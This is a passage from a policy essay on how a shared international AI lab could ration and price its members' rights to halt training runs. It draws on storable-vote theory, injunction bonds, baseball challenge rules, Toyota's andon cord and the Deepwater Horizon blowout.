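The lab could charge the earlier model's $50 million fine whenever a member halts work and never opens its sealed file to a reviewer. A member that halted work for 7 days on a pretext would lose $36.8 million. An honest member would still halt if it put the probability of a $2 billion loss above about 2.9%, and a government with intercepted proof of a theft would put it far higher. The rule would mostly discourage halts based on secret hints, such as one informant's rumour, and some of those hints would be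 true.

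## Limits on the number of halts a member may call

A member whose halt lapses can order another as soon as it finds a new reason. A halt budget limits how often it can do this, for instance to three times a year. It also encourages the member to save its halts for what matters most to it, because if it uses one on a trade dispute, it may have none left for a run it fears.

### Why scarcity can reveal sincerity

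In *Storable votes* (2005), the economist Alessandra Casella studied the same idea in committees that meet regularly. Each member gets one vote per meeting and may save it for a later meeting. Suppose two members disagree about two decisions, and each privately rates how much each decision matters to it from 0 to 10.

| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 9 | 2 |
| Member B | 3 | 8 |

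If each member casts one vote per decision, both decisions tie, and settling them by coin toss gives each member 5.5 points on average, or 11 together. If they can save votes, A votes on the first decision and wins 1–0, while B saves its vote and wins the second 2–1. A gets 9 points and B gets 8, or 17 together. Neither needs to know the other's ratings. If every rating is equally likely, then by Casella's result each member should vote at the first meeting if it rates the decision at 5 or more, and otherwise save its vote.

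Casella proves that two voters can always expect to gain from being able to save votes for later meetings. Groups of three or more can lose, because everyone casts all their remaining votes at the last meeting, however little they care about the issue. A member with saved votes may then beat two others who care more. A longer series of meetings makes this less of a problem.

*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested the scheme on 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row. A computer gave each student a private value between −100 and 100 for each proposal, and the student earned money if the outcome matched the sign of that value. Each student had one ordinary vote per proposal and two or three bonus votes to use on any of them, but saw only their value for the current proposal.

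On average, the students captured 93% of the available gain over ordinary voting. Few followed the best strategy exactly, but it was enough that nearly all spent more votes when they cared more. Total surplus, measured against a random decision whenever a group disagreed, rose by 38% in pairs and 4% in groups of six, but fell by 3% in groups of three. The weak results in larger groups matter less for halts, because a member can order one without outvoting anybody.

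Jackson and Sonnenschein proved a more general result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, in print 2007). Suppose a member feels strongly about half of all decisions, and the organiser knows this. The organiser can require it to mark exactly half of them as important. If the member marks a trivial decision, it must leave an important one unmarked, so it does best by being as truthful as the quota allows. With enough decisions, the quota forces it to lie about only a tiny share of them. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel's *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (2022) loosened one bound in the original paper, but the theorem still holds.

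Jackson and Sonnenschein credit Robert Townsend with an early version of this idea from 1982, in which a person with an unsteady income can claim a bad year only a limited number of times. A halt budget similarly limits how many times a member can claim danger.

### Where the theory does not fit

The quota works only if the organiser knows how often strong cases occur. Nobody knows how often a frontier training run will look dangerous, and a member will see too few alarms for the average to be much help. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculated that if a doctor must prescribe three drugs to 200 patients in fixed proportions, on average at most 10% of the patients get the wrong drug. A government with one or two alarms a year has far fewer cases over which its errors could average out.

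The theorem also requires independent decisions, but alarms in a shared lab will tend to cluster. A new training method can produce the same strange behaviour in several runs, and better tests can turn up several problems in a month. A halt budget that suits an ordinary year may therefore run out in the year when the lab most needs halts.

The third problem is that the members share the stakes. In the theory, each member's stake in a decision is its own, but a dangerous model threatens all nine members, so each may wait for another to use a halt. Casella raises a related worry about storable votes, which is that voters who want the same thing but hold different information may save their votes and abstain when their information would have been useful. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that truthful behaviour remains possible when stakes are shared, but that outcomes far from truthful are also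 possible in some settings.

Scarcity has even less effect on the behavior of a member that only wants delay, which will use all its halts because it has no better use for them. If each halt lapses after 7 days, the budget limits the damage to three weeks of idle chips a year, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a halt is sincere.

### Budgets in courts and parliaments

American lawyers can remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, by peremptory challenge. In federal court, each side gets 20 challenges if the prosecution seeks the death penalty, and 3 in civil cases and trials for minor offences. In other felony cases, the defence gets 10 and the prosecution 6. A shared lab could similarly give members more halts in a year with more large runs. Defendants tried together in a non-capital felony case share the 10 challenges unless the judge allows more, which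 is a useful precedent for making members that act as a bloc share one allowance of halts.

Lawyers can ration their jury challenges well because they choose a jury within hours or days and know roughly how many people they have to consider. But a member of a shared lab has to ration halts across runs that nobody has designed yet.

Belgium's constitution lets each language group in parliament halt the same bill only once, but does not limit how many bills a group can halt. Under Article 54, three-quarters of the French-speaking or Dutch-speaking members of either house can trigger this "alarm bell" procedure by signing a motion that explains why a bill would gravely damage relations between the communities. The motion suspends the bill for up to 30 days while the cabinet, which has equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers apart from the prime minister, prepares an opinion.

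The alarm bell dates from 1970, and language groups have used it only twice, in 1985 and 2010. The limit of one use per bill probably explains little of why they use it so rarely. Three-quarters of a language group rarely agree, and its parties usually have ministers who can object before a bill reaches parliament. In 2010 French speakers used it against a bill to split an electoral district around Brussels, and an early election followed before parliament could finish with the bill. A thirty-day delay can therefore block a measure when a deadline is near, as could a halt called just before a launch.

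A limit of one halt per training run would resemble the Belgian rule, but it would be stricter than the re-issue bar, because a member that had used its halt could not call another if new evidence appeared. A run can last for months, and a model that looked harmless in week 3 may behave differently in week 12.

### Baseball's returned challenges

Major League Baseball adopted a more flexible budget in 2026. Each team starts a game with two challenges to the umpire's ball and strike calls, and keeps a challenge if it wins. Only the pitcher, catcher or batter may challenge, immediately and without help. Camera tracking resolves each challenge in about 15 seconds.

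Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 per game, and overturned 5,686 calls, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers, who see the pitch from behind the plate, won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The budget thus kept challenges fairly accurate without making players so cautious that they challenged only calls they were sure were wrong.

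The same figures imply that the two teams together lost about two challenges per game, half of the four they were allowed to lose in nine innings. Before the season, NBC Sports' *MLB's new ABS challenge system explained* predicted that managers would save challenges for the final innings. Some challenges may have gone unused for that reason, but many games probably had few calls worth challenging.

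FanSided's *The 5 MLB teams and catchers who have ABS figured out already* (2026) reported in June that players won 60% of challenges in the first inning and 40% by the ninth. Teams may have been using up challenges that would be worthless after the game. Late calls can also decide a game, which makes a doubtful challenge worth trying. The success rate was only 32% with the bases loaded, when a call matters a great deal, so high stakes probably explain part of the decline.

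Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) found that teams challenged more in the playoffs than in the regular season, and that batters won their challenges more often. Practice is a likelier explanation than teams becoming bolder because the games mattered more, since bolder challenges should have succeeded less often. However, the playoffs had only just begun their second half. Governments would get very little practice at halting training runs.

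In Major League Baseball, a team that has run out of challenges gets one for each extra inning. *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* explains that teams plan for only nine innings, and ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026) adds that unused extra challenges do not accumulate. A shared lab could likewise give extra halts to members who have none left when a run goes on much longer than planned.

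### How many halts a member needs

Suppose a member has an average of 1.5 honest alarms a year, arriving at random. With a budget of three halts, the chance that it has more alarms than halts in a year is

1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2 + 1.5³/6) ≈ 6.6%.

Each member would run short of halts in one year out of 15. If nine members had independent alarms, at least one would run short in 46% of years.

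Returning successful halts, as baseball does with challenges, makes an honest member much less likely to run out. If the other members uphold 80% of its honest halts, it loses an average of only 0.3 halts a year and uses up all three in less than 0.4% of years. It has another alarm after losing the third in only about 0.1% of years.

| Halts per year | Runs short if every halt counts | Runs short if upheld halts are returned |
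|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% of years | 13% |
| 2 | 19% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.1% |

A budget of two with returns therefore protects honest members better than a budget of three without them. The figures in both columns get worse if alarms cluster. In a bad year with an average of four alarms, a budget of three runs short 57% of the time if every halt counts. With returns, the member uses up that budget 4.7% of the time.

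### What a member gives up by halting

The earlier decision model can estimate the dollar cost to a member of having a limited number of halts. Suppose a typical honest alarm concerns a 2% chance of losing $2 billion. A 7-day halt is then worth $40 million to the member, minus its $7.8 million share of the idle cost, or about $32 million. If the member uses a halt now, it may not have it when the next alarm comes. The table multiplies the $32 million by the expected number of honest halts the member would have to forgo over the following year. The columns with returns assume that the other members uphold 80% of honest halts and 6% of pretextual ones.

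| Halts left | Given up, if every halt counts | Given up with returns, honest halt | Given up with returns, pretextual halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.2m | $0.1m | $0.5m |
| 2 | $14.2m | $1.2m | $5.6m |
| 1 | $25.0m | $8.3m | $39m |

Suppose the same member has a one-off chance to gain from delay, such as a negotiation that ends this week. Without a fine, a pretextual halt earns it $13.2 million. If every halt counts against the budget, the member would use one of its three halts on the pretext and save two. If the lab returns upheld halts, it would use two and save one, because honest halts rarely use up the budget and it has more to spare for pretexts. A lab that returns upheld halts should therefore set a smaller budget, and it still needs a penalty to deter the first pretextual halt.

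Scarcity also discourages honest halts. If every halt counts against the limit, a member with one halt left would wait until the danger reached about 1.6%, compared with 0.39% when halts are unlimited and carry no penalty. With returns, it would wait until 0.81%. Such hoarding leads to missed halts, and it would affect cautious governments most because they expect to need their halts later. These figures assume a member thinks an alarm today is as likely to win support as any other. A member with weak evidence would hoard more.

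### Who decides that a halt succeeded

Unlike a strike call in baseball, which a camera can check, a halt cannot be shown to be right within a week. If a confirmation vote decides whether a member gets a halt back, a majority that wants to race can use up a worried member's budget by voting down its halts. If the technical panel decides, it will return most halts, including some clever pretexts, because it checks only that a concern is plausible and untested. Returning a halt if either the vote or the panel supports it would protect honest members best. This would also return some pretextual halts, but the lab could take those back after the audit.

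Withdrawn halts need their own rule. In the earlier example of leaked test answers, the member found the leak on the second day. If a withdrawn halt counted toward its limit, the member might keep the run stopped until day 5 in the hope that the panel would return the halt. But a member could order a string of two-day halts if withdrawn ones never counted.

The lab could avoid both problems by limiting the total days a member may halt the run, instead of the number of halts. A member with 21 days a year would use two on the halt over the leaked answers and have 19 left. Counting every halt as at least two days would discourage members from calling a series of very short ones, each of which interrupts the run. A day budget also gives members a reason to end a mistaken halt early, which a budget of three halts does not.

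### Leftovers at the end of the year

A budget that resets on 1 January encourages members to use up their remaining halts in December. If every halt counts against the budget, the member in the example gives up $25 million by using its last halt in January, but only $3.8 million by using it on 1 December, because it probably won't have another alarm that month. If it halted only for honest alarms, it would end the year with an average of 1.6 of its three halts left. If it valued delay equally at any time, it would save its halts for honest alarms until December, then use the rest to stop the lab for about 11 more days.

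A rolling limit removes the incentive to use up leftover halts before they expire. Each halt a member uses becomes available again 12 months later, so using one always leaves the member with one fewer for a year, and unused halts have no expiry date. The lab should not let unused halts accumulate, because a member could then save them for several years and stop work for months. A member about to leave the lab would still have a reason to use its remaining halts, so the lab might reduce that member's limit once it gives notice.

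### Provoked halts and blocs

Casella warns that whoever controls the order of votes might exhaust an opponent's votes before the decision that matters. In a shared lab, managers or a rival member could do this by scheduling alarming but harmless experiments early in the year. For example, they might train a small model to imitate an escape attempt without logging that they had requested the behavior. A worried member would halt the run, learn the explanation and have one fewer halt left. Halts are visible to all members, so everyone would know how many remained.

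Managers could prevent honest misunderstandings by announcing such experiments in advance. If a misunderstanding still leads to a halt, the lab should judge the halt by what the member could have known when ordering it. If someone withheld the innocent explanation, the lab should not count the halt against the member's limit.

A bloc can avoid individual limits by taking turns. Three allies with three 7-day halts each could stop the lab for 63 days a year, at a cost of $630 million in idle chips. All nine members together could stop it for 189 days. The re-issue bar prevents this only if the halts rest on the same facts. But large runs produce enough odd test results for the three allies to base each of their nine halts on a different one. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that coalitions gain almost nothing from manipulating linked decisions, but only when the number of decisions is very large.

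Allies could share a budget of halts, along the lines of the federal jury rule. That would work for a declared alliance, but other blocs would deny that they exist, and five members that share intelligence may have good reason to share the same fear. It would be better to count rejected halts across all members. After four in a year, for instance, every further halt could need a second member's support within a day. Reaching four should not block halts altogether, because a bloc that wanted to race could then use up everyone's allowance by calling four weak halts early in the year.

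### A danger after the last halt

Under a hard cap, a member that has used all its halts cannot call another, however strong its evidence. It could ask another member to call the halt, and with nine members, at least one will usually have a halt left. But a small member may have no ally willing to offend the largest shareholder, and it may be unable to share its evidence.

Under a rising requirement, a member can always order another halt, but each one is harder to keep in force. After two rejected halts in 12 months, a member's next order could still take effect at once but would end after 24 hours unless other members supported it. The number of supporters required matters a good deal, given the earlier probabilities of support (0.4 for an honest but unproven halt and 0.2 for a pretextual one).

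| Supporters needed | Honest but unproven halts that continue | Pretextual halts that continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 83% |
| 2 | 89% | 50% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% |

Requiring only one supporter would filter out very little, so the lab could require two for the third halt and three for any later one. A member acting on a pretext would still get its 24 hours, but would gain only $1.9 million from them.

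A hard cap is simpler, and it lets the lab calculate the most time it can lose to halts that the other members reject. Rising requirements don't set a maximum, because a member could order many one-day halts on different facts. A fee that rises with each use could discourage that. Rising requirements also leave an isolated member with only a one-day halt against a majority that wants to race. To protect that member, the treaty could list certain dangers in advance and exempt halts over them from both the budget and the need for extra supporters. The technical panel would have to confirm within the first day that the listed event had probably occurred, or members would claim the exemption for every halt.

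## Bonds, fees and other costs for the halting member

Rationing halts does little to restrain a member that only wants delay, so a treaty may also have to make halting expensive. It can do so in four main ways.

| Scheme | Who pays | When | How much | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Every halting member | On ordering the halt | A fixed sum | Nobody |
| Share of the idle cost | Every halting member | For each day of the halt | A percentage of the daily loss | Accountants, who measure the loss |
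| Bond | A member that abused the right | It deposits the money in advance and loses it after an audit | All or part of the deposit | Auditors |
| Non-monetary costs | Every halting member, or only an abusive one | After the halt or the audit | Votes, or months of access to the model | The treaty or the auditors |

In the earlier decision model, a charge that ignores motive deters a member from halting on a pretext only if a 7-day halt costs the member more than the $21 million it gains from the delay. An honest member would face the same cost, and would wait to halt until it put the probability of danger at about 1%. Either a flat fee of $13.2 million on top of the member's usual ninth of the idle cost, or an increase in its share to 30%, would be about enough to deter the pretext. The flat fee makes short halts much more expensive than the 30% share does. The member that found leaked test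 answers after two days would pay $15.4 million under the flat fee, but only $6 million under the 30% share.

If reviewers were as accurate as in that model, a bond of about $22 million would deter the same member from halting on a pretext, while an honest member would halt at a danger of 0.5%. Members should deposit their bonds when they join the lab, because a finance ministry might need days to release the money and the halt can't wait that long.

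Non-monetary penalties are harder to target at members that abuse the halt. Suppose a member that halts a run gets the finished model three months after everyone else. A member that fears the model should mind the delay less than one that wants it and is only using the halt to bargain. But a member with a strong national programme, which has the clearest motive for delay, would lose little. A small member with no other frontier model would lose most, even if its halt had led the lab to fix a real fault.

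Losing votes is a familiar penalty for governments. Some arms-control treaties include it, and a country that owes the UN two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. In the Forethought plan, the founders together have only just enough votes to deploy a model, so if one small founder lost its votes, the others would need an outside investor's support. Even if members can lose other votes, they should keep their votes on halts. Otherwise, a majority that wanted to race could take away its opponents' votes and then outvote them.

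### Paying for a wrong injunction

The American rule on restraining orders, Rule 65(c), also covers preliminary injunctions, which can stop a defendant from doing something until a trial decides whether it is lawful. The applicant must give security, in an amount the court considers proper, to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. Crouch (2026), in *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer*, explains that applicants rarely deposit cash. They buy a bond from an insurer for a small percentage of its value each year, and must repay the insurer for anything it pays the defendant. Without a bond, the defendant usually gets nothing for its losses. When a court stopped Apotex from selling a generic version of the blood thinner Plavix in 2006, it set the bond at $400 million, a tenth of what Apotex had asked for.

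An applicant for an injunction pays out on its bond if the defendant turns out to have had the right to act, even if the applicant sued in good faith. A halting member, by contrast, would lose its bond only for abuse. An Idaho law against bad-faith patent claims is a closer model. A court applying it required two companies to post an $8 million bond in a dispute with the chipmaker Micron (Lourie 2025, *Micron Technology Inc. v. Longhorn IP LLC*). The law lets a court waive the bond if the claimant shows that it has enough assets to pay, according to JD Supra. A shared lab should not copy this waiver. All its members could afford to pay, but a government that has just been accused of bad faith may refuse, and its assets are hard to seize.

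American courts reduce or waive security for several reasons:

- **No harm to the defendant.** Brinkema (2026) required no bond for an order blocking payments from a US government fund, because nothing in the record showed that the order would harm the government.
- **Poor applicants.** Residents of St Croix in the Virgin Islands won an order that made an oil refinery keep supplying bottled water after it had polluted theirs. The court set the bond at $50,000, far below the programme's cost. *Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation* (2026) explains that a court may do this only if it finds that the applicants cannot post the full amount, and after weighing the hardship to each side.
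- **Access to the courts.** In a 2025 case about diversity programmes, a judge set the bond at zero dollars because a large one would have kept the challengers out of court, according to The Dispatch.

The US government never has to give security. For other parties, concern about a chilling effect does not always justify waiving a bond. A Delaware judge cited that concern when he waived the bond for a drug company that wanted to block a generic competitor. An appeals court overturned the waiver in July 2026 because the applicable precedents require a bond for an order that stops a company from making money.

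This much discretion produces erratic results. Law360's *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* describes two groups of retirees who sued over similar benefit cuts in the 1990s. One had to post a $250 bond and the other $7 million. Defendants can also use bonds to deter challengers. In a March 2025 memorandum, the president told federal agencies to request security from anyone seeking an injunction against the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 1 Limitation on Enforcement of Contempt Orders* (2025). A shared lab should fix the size of its bonds in the treaty, so that members who dislike a particular halt cannot raise the amount.

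### When the applicant is a public authority

English courts ask for a promise instead of a deposit. Under the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* (2025), an applicant for an interim injunction normally has to give a cross-undertaking, which is a promise to pay any damages that the court later thinks the applicant should pay. 8 New Square's *AstraZeneca AB & Anor v KRKA dd Novo Mesto & Anor* (2015) reports an order for more than £27 million over an injunction against a generic drug. A court may refuse an injunction to an applicant too poor to keep the promise, but in some environmental cases it must take care not to make the claim prohibitively expensive.

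Public authorities enforcing the law usually don't have to make the promise. In 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, froze the assets of businesses that it accused of promoting shares illegally. Barclays, which held some of the accounts, wanted the FSA to cover any losses that the freeze caused to outsiders. Mance (2013), in *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc*, gave the UK Supreme Court's unanimous reasons for refusing. He reasoned that a private claimant chooses to sue in its own interest, so it should back that interest with its own assets. A regulator has a duty to act for the public and a limited budget, and might hold back if every mistake could cost it money. Barclays cited the legal scholar Adrian Zuckerman, who had answered this argument by saying that making the promise, known as a cross-undertaking, makes officials more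 careful before they interfere with someone's freedom. Mance also conceded that innocent people may suffer losses that nobody compensates.

A member that halts a dangerous run in good faith resembles the regulator, since it acts for all nine members and many people outside the lab, while a member that halts a run to help its own companies resembles the private claimant. Similarly, the FSA's legal protection from damages claims did not cover acts in bad faith.

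The FSA agreed to pay the costs that Barclays and other outsiders incurred by obeying the order. Mance accepted this because such costs are much more limited than losses. A halting member could similarly pay a small fixed sum towards the technical panel's work without risking an open-ended bill for idle chips.

### Detained ships and blocked imports

Port inspectors can detain a foreign ship they consider unsafe. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, a ship unduly detained or delayed is entitled to compensation. Owners rarely obtain it, although inspectors in Europe alone detain several hundred ships a year. EU law makes the owner prove that the detention was undue. In Britain, an arbitrator must award compensation only if the inspector had no valid basis for the detention and no reasonable grounds for believing there was one, so the government pays nothing for an inspector's reasonable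 mistake.

Canadian inspectors held the Lantau Peak, a Malaysian cargo ship, in Vancouver for about four months in 1997 because of corrosion. Its owners won damages in 2004 but lost them on appeal the next year. A right to compensation that hardly anyone can use probably does little to make inspectors careful, though it also does little to discourage them from detaining ships.

Under the WTO's safeguards agreement, a government that restricts imports as an emergency measure to protect an industry should offer its trading partners something of equal value, such as lower tariffs on other goods, even if the measure follows the rules. If the two sides cannot agree within 30 days, the partners may withdraw trade benefits they had given that government. But they must wait three years if the measure follows the rules and responds to an absolute rise in imports.

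The negotiators added this free period because the older rules had driven governments to avoid the official procedure. Governments pressed exporters into "voluntary" limits, such as Japan's limits on car exports to the US from 1981, instead of invoking the escape clause and facing retaliation. But three years is long enough to misuse. The US kept its 2002 steel tariffs for about 20 months and withdrew them only after the WTO had ruled against them and the EU had threatened to retaliate. A shared lab could make the first two days of a halt free, which would cover many quick false alarms and be worth only $3.8 million to the member in the model that halts on a pretext.

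### The day-care fine

A charge can also change how people think about what they are doing. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child not collected by then. After four weeks of counting late pick-ups, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17. The other four never had a fine.

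| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have feared a serious penalty, such as the child's expulsion, if they were late too often, until the fine led them to think that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they should not exploit, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The service was also cheap, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Both explanations fit the fact that lateness did not fall after the fine ended, but the centres recorded it for only four more weeks.

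The result may not be general. In surveys that describe a similar day-care centre, people expect a fine to make them more punctual. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people to do a task and let them leave extra work to a partner. Making them compensate the partner did not change how many did the task overall, but it made people who cared about others less likely to do it and more selfish people more likely. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, the people who cared about others became more likely to do the task, apparently because they could no longer see the payment as a fair exchange.

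In a shared lab, a fee could weaken two obligations. A government halting work on a pretext could say that it had paid for the delay and owed nobody an explanation. A government with a real worry might come to see a halt as an optional purchase and feel less obliged to warn the others. The risk is greatest with a small fee. If the lab charged $5 million per halt, the pretextual member in the model would still gain $8.2 million from a week's delay, and could cite the payment to its critics.

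A bond is less likely to have this effect, because the member gets its money back unless auditors find that it broke the rules. The treaty should also state that losing the bond doesn't excuse the abuse, and that a second abuse brings a heavier penalty. Kornhauser and colleagues' result suggests sending the money to an outside body instead of the other members, which would also remove those members' financial interest in a finding of abuse. But the recipient should not be too popular a cause, because a government could then present its penalty as a donation.

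The timing of a charge may also matter. In an experiment in *Fee vs Fine*, people could take money but faced a penalty for doing so. They took less if they had to pay beforehand, while an equal fine afterwards had no significant overall effect. A bond is in between, since the member pays beforehand but may get the money back. A finance ministry may be more calculating about prices than a parent is, but ministers also don't want to look like rule-breakers.

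### Large and small members

The American economy is more than 100 times the size of New Zealand's, so a penalty large enough to cause a political row in New Zealand might go unnoticed in the United States. Bonds could instead be scaled by equity or national income. Equity is easy to use because the treaty already records it, but it is a crude measure of wealth. The eight smaller founders in the Forethought plan hold just under 2% each on average, and they include both Germany and New Zealand, whose economies differ in size by a factor of almost twenty. National income is a better measure of ability to pay, but it would still set some bonds too low.

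If nine bonds averaging $50 million were scaled by the founders' equity, the US would deposit about $349 million and a typical small founder $12.6 million. If the members also split the idle cost by equity, a small founder that valued a week's delay at $21 million would pay only $1.3 million of it. Even with a 60% chance of losing its bond, that founder would expect a net gain of about $12 million. To deter it, the lab would need a bond of about $33 million, however small the founder's economy.

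The bond therefore has to match what a member could gain from delay. Wealth is only a rough guide to that gain, and the size of the member's national AI programme might be a better one. A large country with several frontier companies could gain far more than $21 million from a week's delay, but a small country might gain just as much by winning a concession in a negotiation. The lab could require at least $33 million from every member and more from those with large programmes.

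A small member may be unable to explain to its taxpayers why it paid for a halt that helped everyone. A common fund would address this problem. All members would pay into it each year, and it would refund the halting member's share of the idle cost whenever the others upheld the halt. In the model with equal shares, suppose the others uphold 80% of honest halts and 6% of pretextual ones, as before, and the fine for abuse is the usual $50 million. With the fund, an honest member would halt once the danger reached 0.33% instead of 0.64%, while a member halting on a pretext would expect to lose $16.3 million instead of $16.8 million.

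The fund would not add to the lab's total costs, since it only moves money between members. If each of nine members had 1.5 honest alarms a year and halted for a week each time, the fund would pay out about $84 million a year. Members could contribute according to national income without weakening the penalty for abuse. The main weakness is that a majority that wanted to race could vote down a halt and also deny the refund. If the technical panel's support also earned a refund, a member that halted on a pretext and always got a refund would still expect to lose $9 million because of the fine.

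### Whether honest mistakes should be free

Suppose a member estimates a 1% chance that a run is dangerous. In the earlier example, stopping the run for a week would save the nine members $110 million on average. But if the estimate is right, 99 of every 100 such halts will stop a harmless run. If the member had to pay $30 million whenever its fear proved unfounded, each halt would cost it $29.7 million on average, so the charge would deter it almost as much as a flat $30 million fee. A smaller charge would deter fewer worthwhile halts but would still deter some, because the member already bears part of the cost of a halt that protects everyone. On this argument, the lab should charge nothing for an honest mistake, and perhaps even refund the member's share of the idle cost.

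A member that pays nothing for mistakes has less reason to check its evidence. Its scientists might need a few hours to find out whether test answers had leaked into the training data, while each day of halt costs the lab $10 million. If the fund refunded the member's share even for false alarms, the member would save no money by checking. It might still care about its reputation and its remaining halts, and studies of workers who can stop production give some idea of how much these concerns matter. A fee would encourage checking, but members that had checked everything they could would also have to pay it.

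The lab could instead charge for avoidable delay. A member could order a halt at once and free of charge, but would have to run a short list of standard checks within the first 24 hours, provided the lab gave it access. If it missed the deadline for a check that later ended the halt, it would pay part of the idle cost for the days wasted. In the leaked-answers example, a member that ran the leak check on the first day would pay nothing, even if the result took until the second day. A member that waited until day 6 would pay for about four days. Auditors could judge this more easily than motive, because the lab's logs would record when the member ran each check.

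## How people use safety stops when stopping is costly to them

In the decision model, a higher expected penalty for halting always raises the level of danger at which an honest member halts work. Real people are less predictable. Workers and pilots often don't use a stop even when it carries no formal penalty, and train passengers sometimes pull the alarm for fun.

### A cord that calls for help

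Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord, known as the andon cord, when they find a fault or cannot finish a job in time. The pull summons a team leader, and the two try to fix the problem while the car keeps moving (Lean Blog, 2026). The line stops only if the problem remains when the car reaches the next fixed position. An early version had a call button that lit a yellow lamp, which turned red when the line stopped (Lean Blog, *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?*, 2026).

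Workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky pull the cord often, though reports differ on how often. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites a Toyota virtual tour for an average of 5,000 pulls a day, or two and a half for each of the 2,000 vehicles built. A 2007 BBC report put the figure at 2,000 a week. It also reported that workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled their cord only twice a week, and blamed this on a long history of mistrust between workers and managers. The two plants differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from mistrust.

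Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's production system, held that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. A manager who sees few cord pulls should therefore ask whether workers are hiding problems. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) argues that a worker's reputation for pulling the cord depends on what the supervisor does in the first ten seconds, and that the team should treat a false alarm as a good catch. The post gives a practitioner's opinion and no data.

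A shared lab could copy the two steps. A member would first raise a formal concern, which would bring in the technical panel while the run continued. If the panel had not resolved the concern by the next scheduled save, the run would halt at that point, so the lab would lose no completed work. Members would still need the power to halt at once, because some dangers would require action before the next save.

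### Stop-work authority

Many construction and energy companies tell all workers they may stop a job that looks unsafe, a right known as stop-work authority. Figures on how often workers use it are scarce. In a survey of more than 2,600 employees published in the magazine Drilling Contractor in 2011, respondents said they stepped in on about two of every five unsafe acts they saw. A common reason for staying silent was fear that the other person would become defensive or angry. The survey relied on memory, and stepping in can mean just a quiet word with a colleague, so workers may stop whole jobs less often.

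*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) summarises an earlier study by Weber and colleagues, in which focus groups mentioned fear of other people's reactions, job security and disagreement about the risk as obstacles to stopping work. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier, as did a written policy that workers could point to. In a survey mentioned in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, many employees feared retaliation. A company can forbid penalties such as job loss and retaliation, but changing its rules won't stop colleagues from getting angry.

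Havinga spent three months at a water utility and went out with six of its repair crews. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They saw this as finding the best way to finish the job, not as a safety decision. Safety procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely made them do it, because the next crew would probably face the same problem. Six crews at one company are a small sample, but Havinga recorded what people did as well as what they said.

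Stopping was easy for these crews because the job still got done. If managers of a shared lab kept other work ready to run on the chips, a halt there would likewise look less like a failure.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean, which owned the rig, had given everyone on board the authority to stop unsafe work. Investigators from the federal offshore regulator concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings contributed to the blowout.

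The clearest warning came a few hours before the explosion. The crew lowered the pressure in the well to test whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. The pressure in the drill pipe climbed back to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that the well was leaking. According to the presidential commission on the disaster, some of the crew attributed this to a "bladder effect". Every expert the commission met dismissed that theory. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow and carried on.

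The crew had reason to hurry, because the well was about six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget. Some may also have been afraid to report problems. In a survey a month earlier, 46% of crew members questioned thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But people who have persuaded themselves that a reading is harmless see nothing to report, so a promise of no reprisals might not have saved the rig. The inquiries could not establish how much each cause contributed.

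Operators at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas made a similar mistake in 2014. Perez recounts that they blamed high-pressure alarms on a long-standing problem with condensed water, and four workers died in a release of toxic gas. In a shared lab, the familiar explanation for an odd test result will be a scoring fault, and it will usually be correct. The lab could require anyone who dismisses a result for that reason to name a test that could prove them wrong, and to run it before training goes much further.

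### Pilots who land anyway

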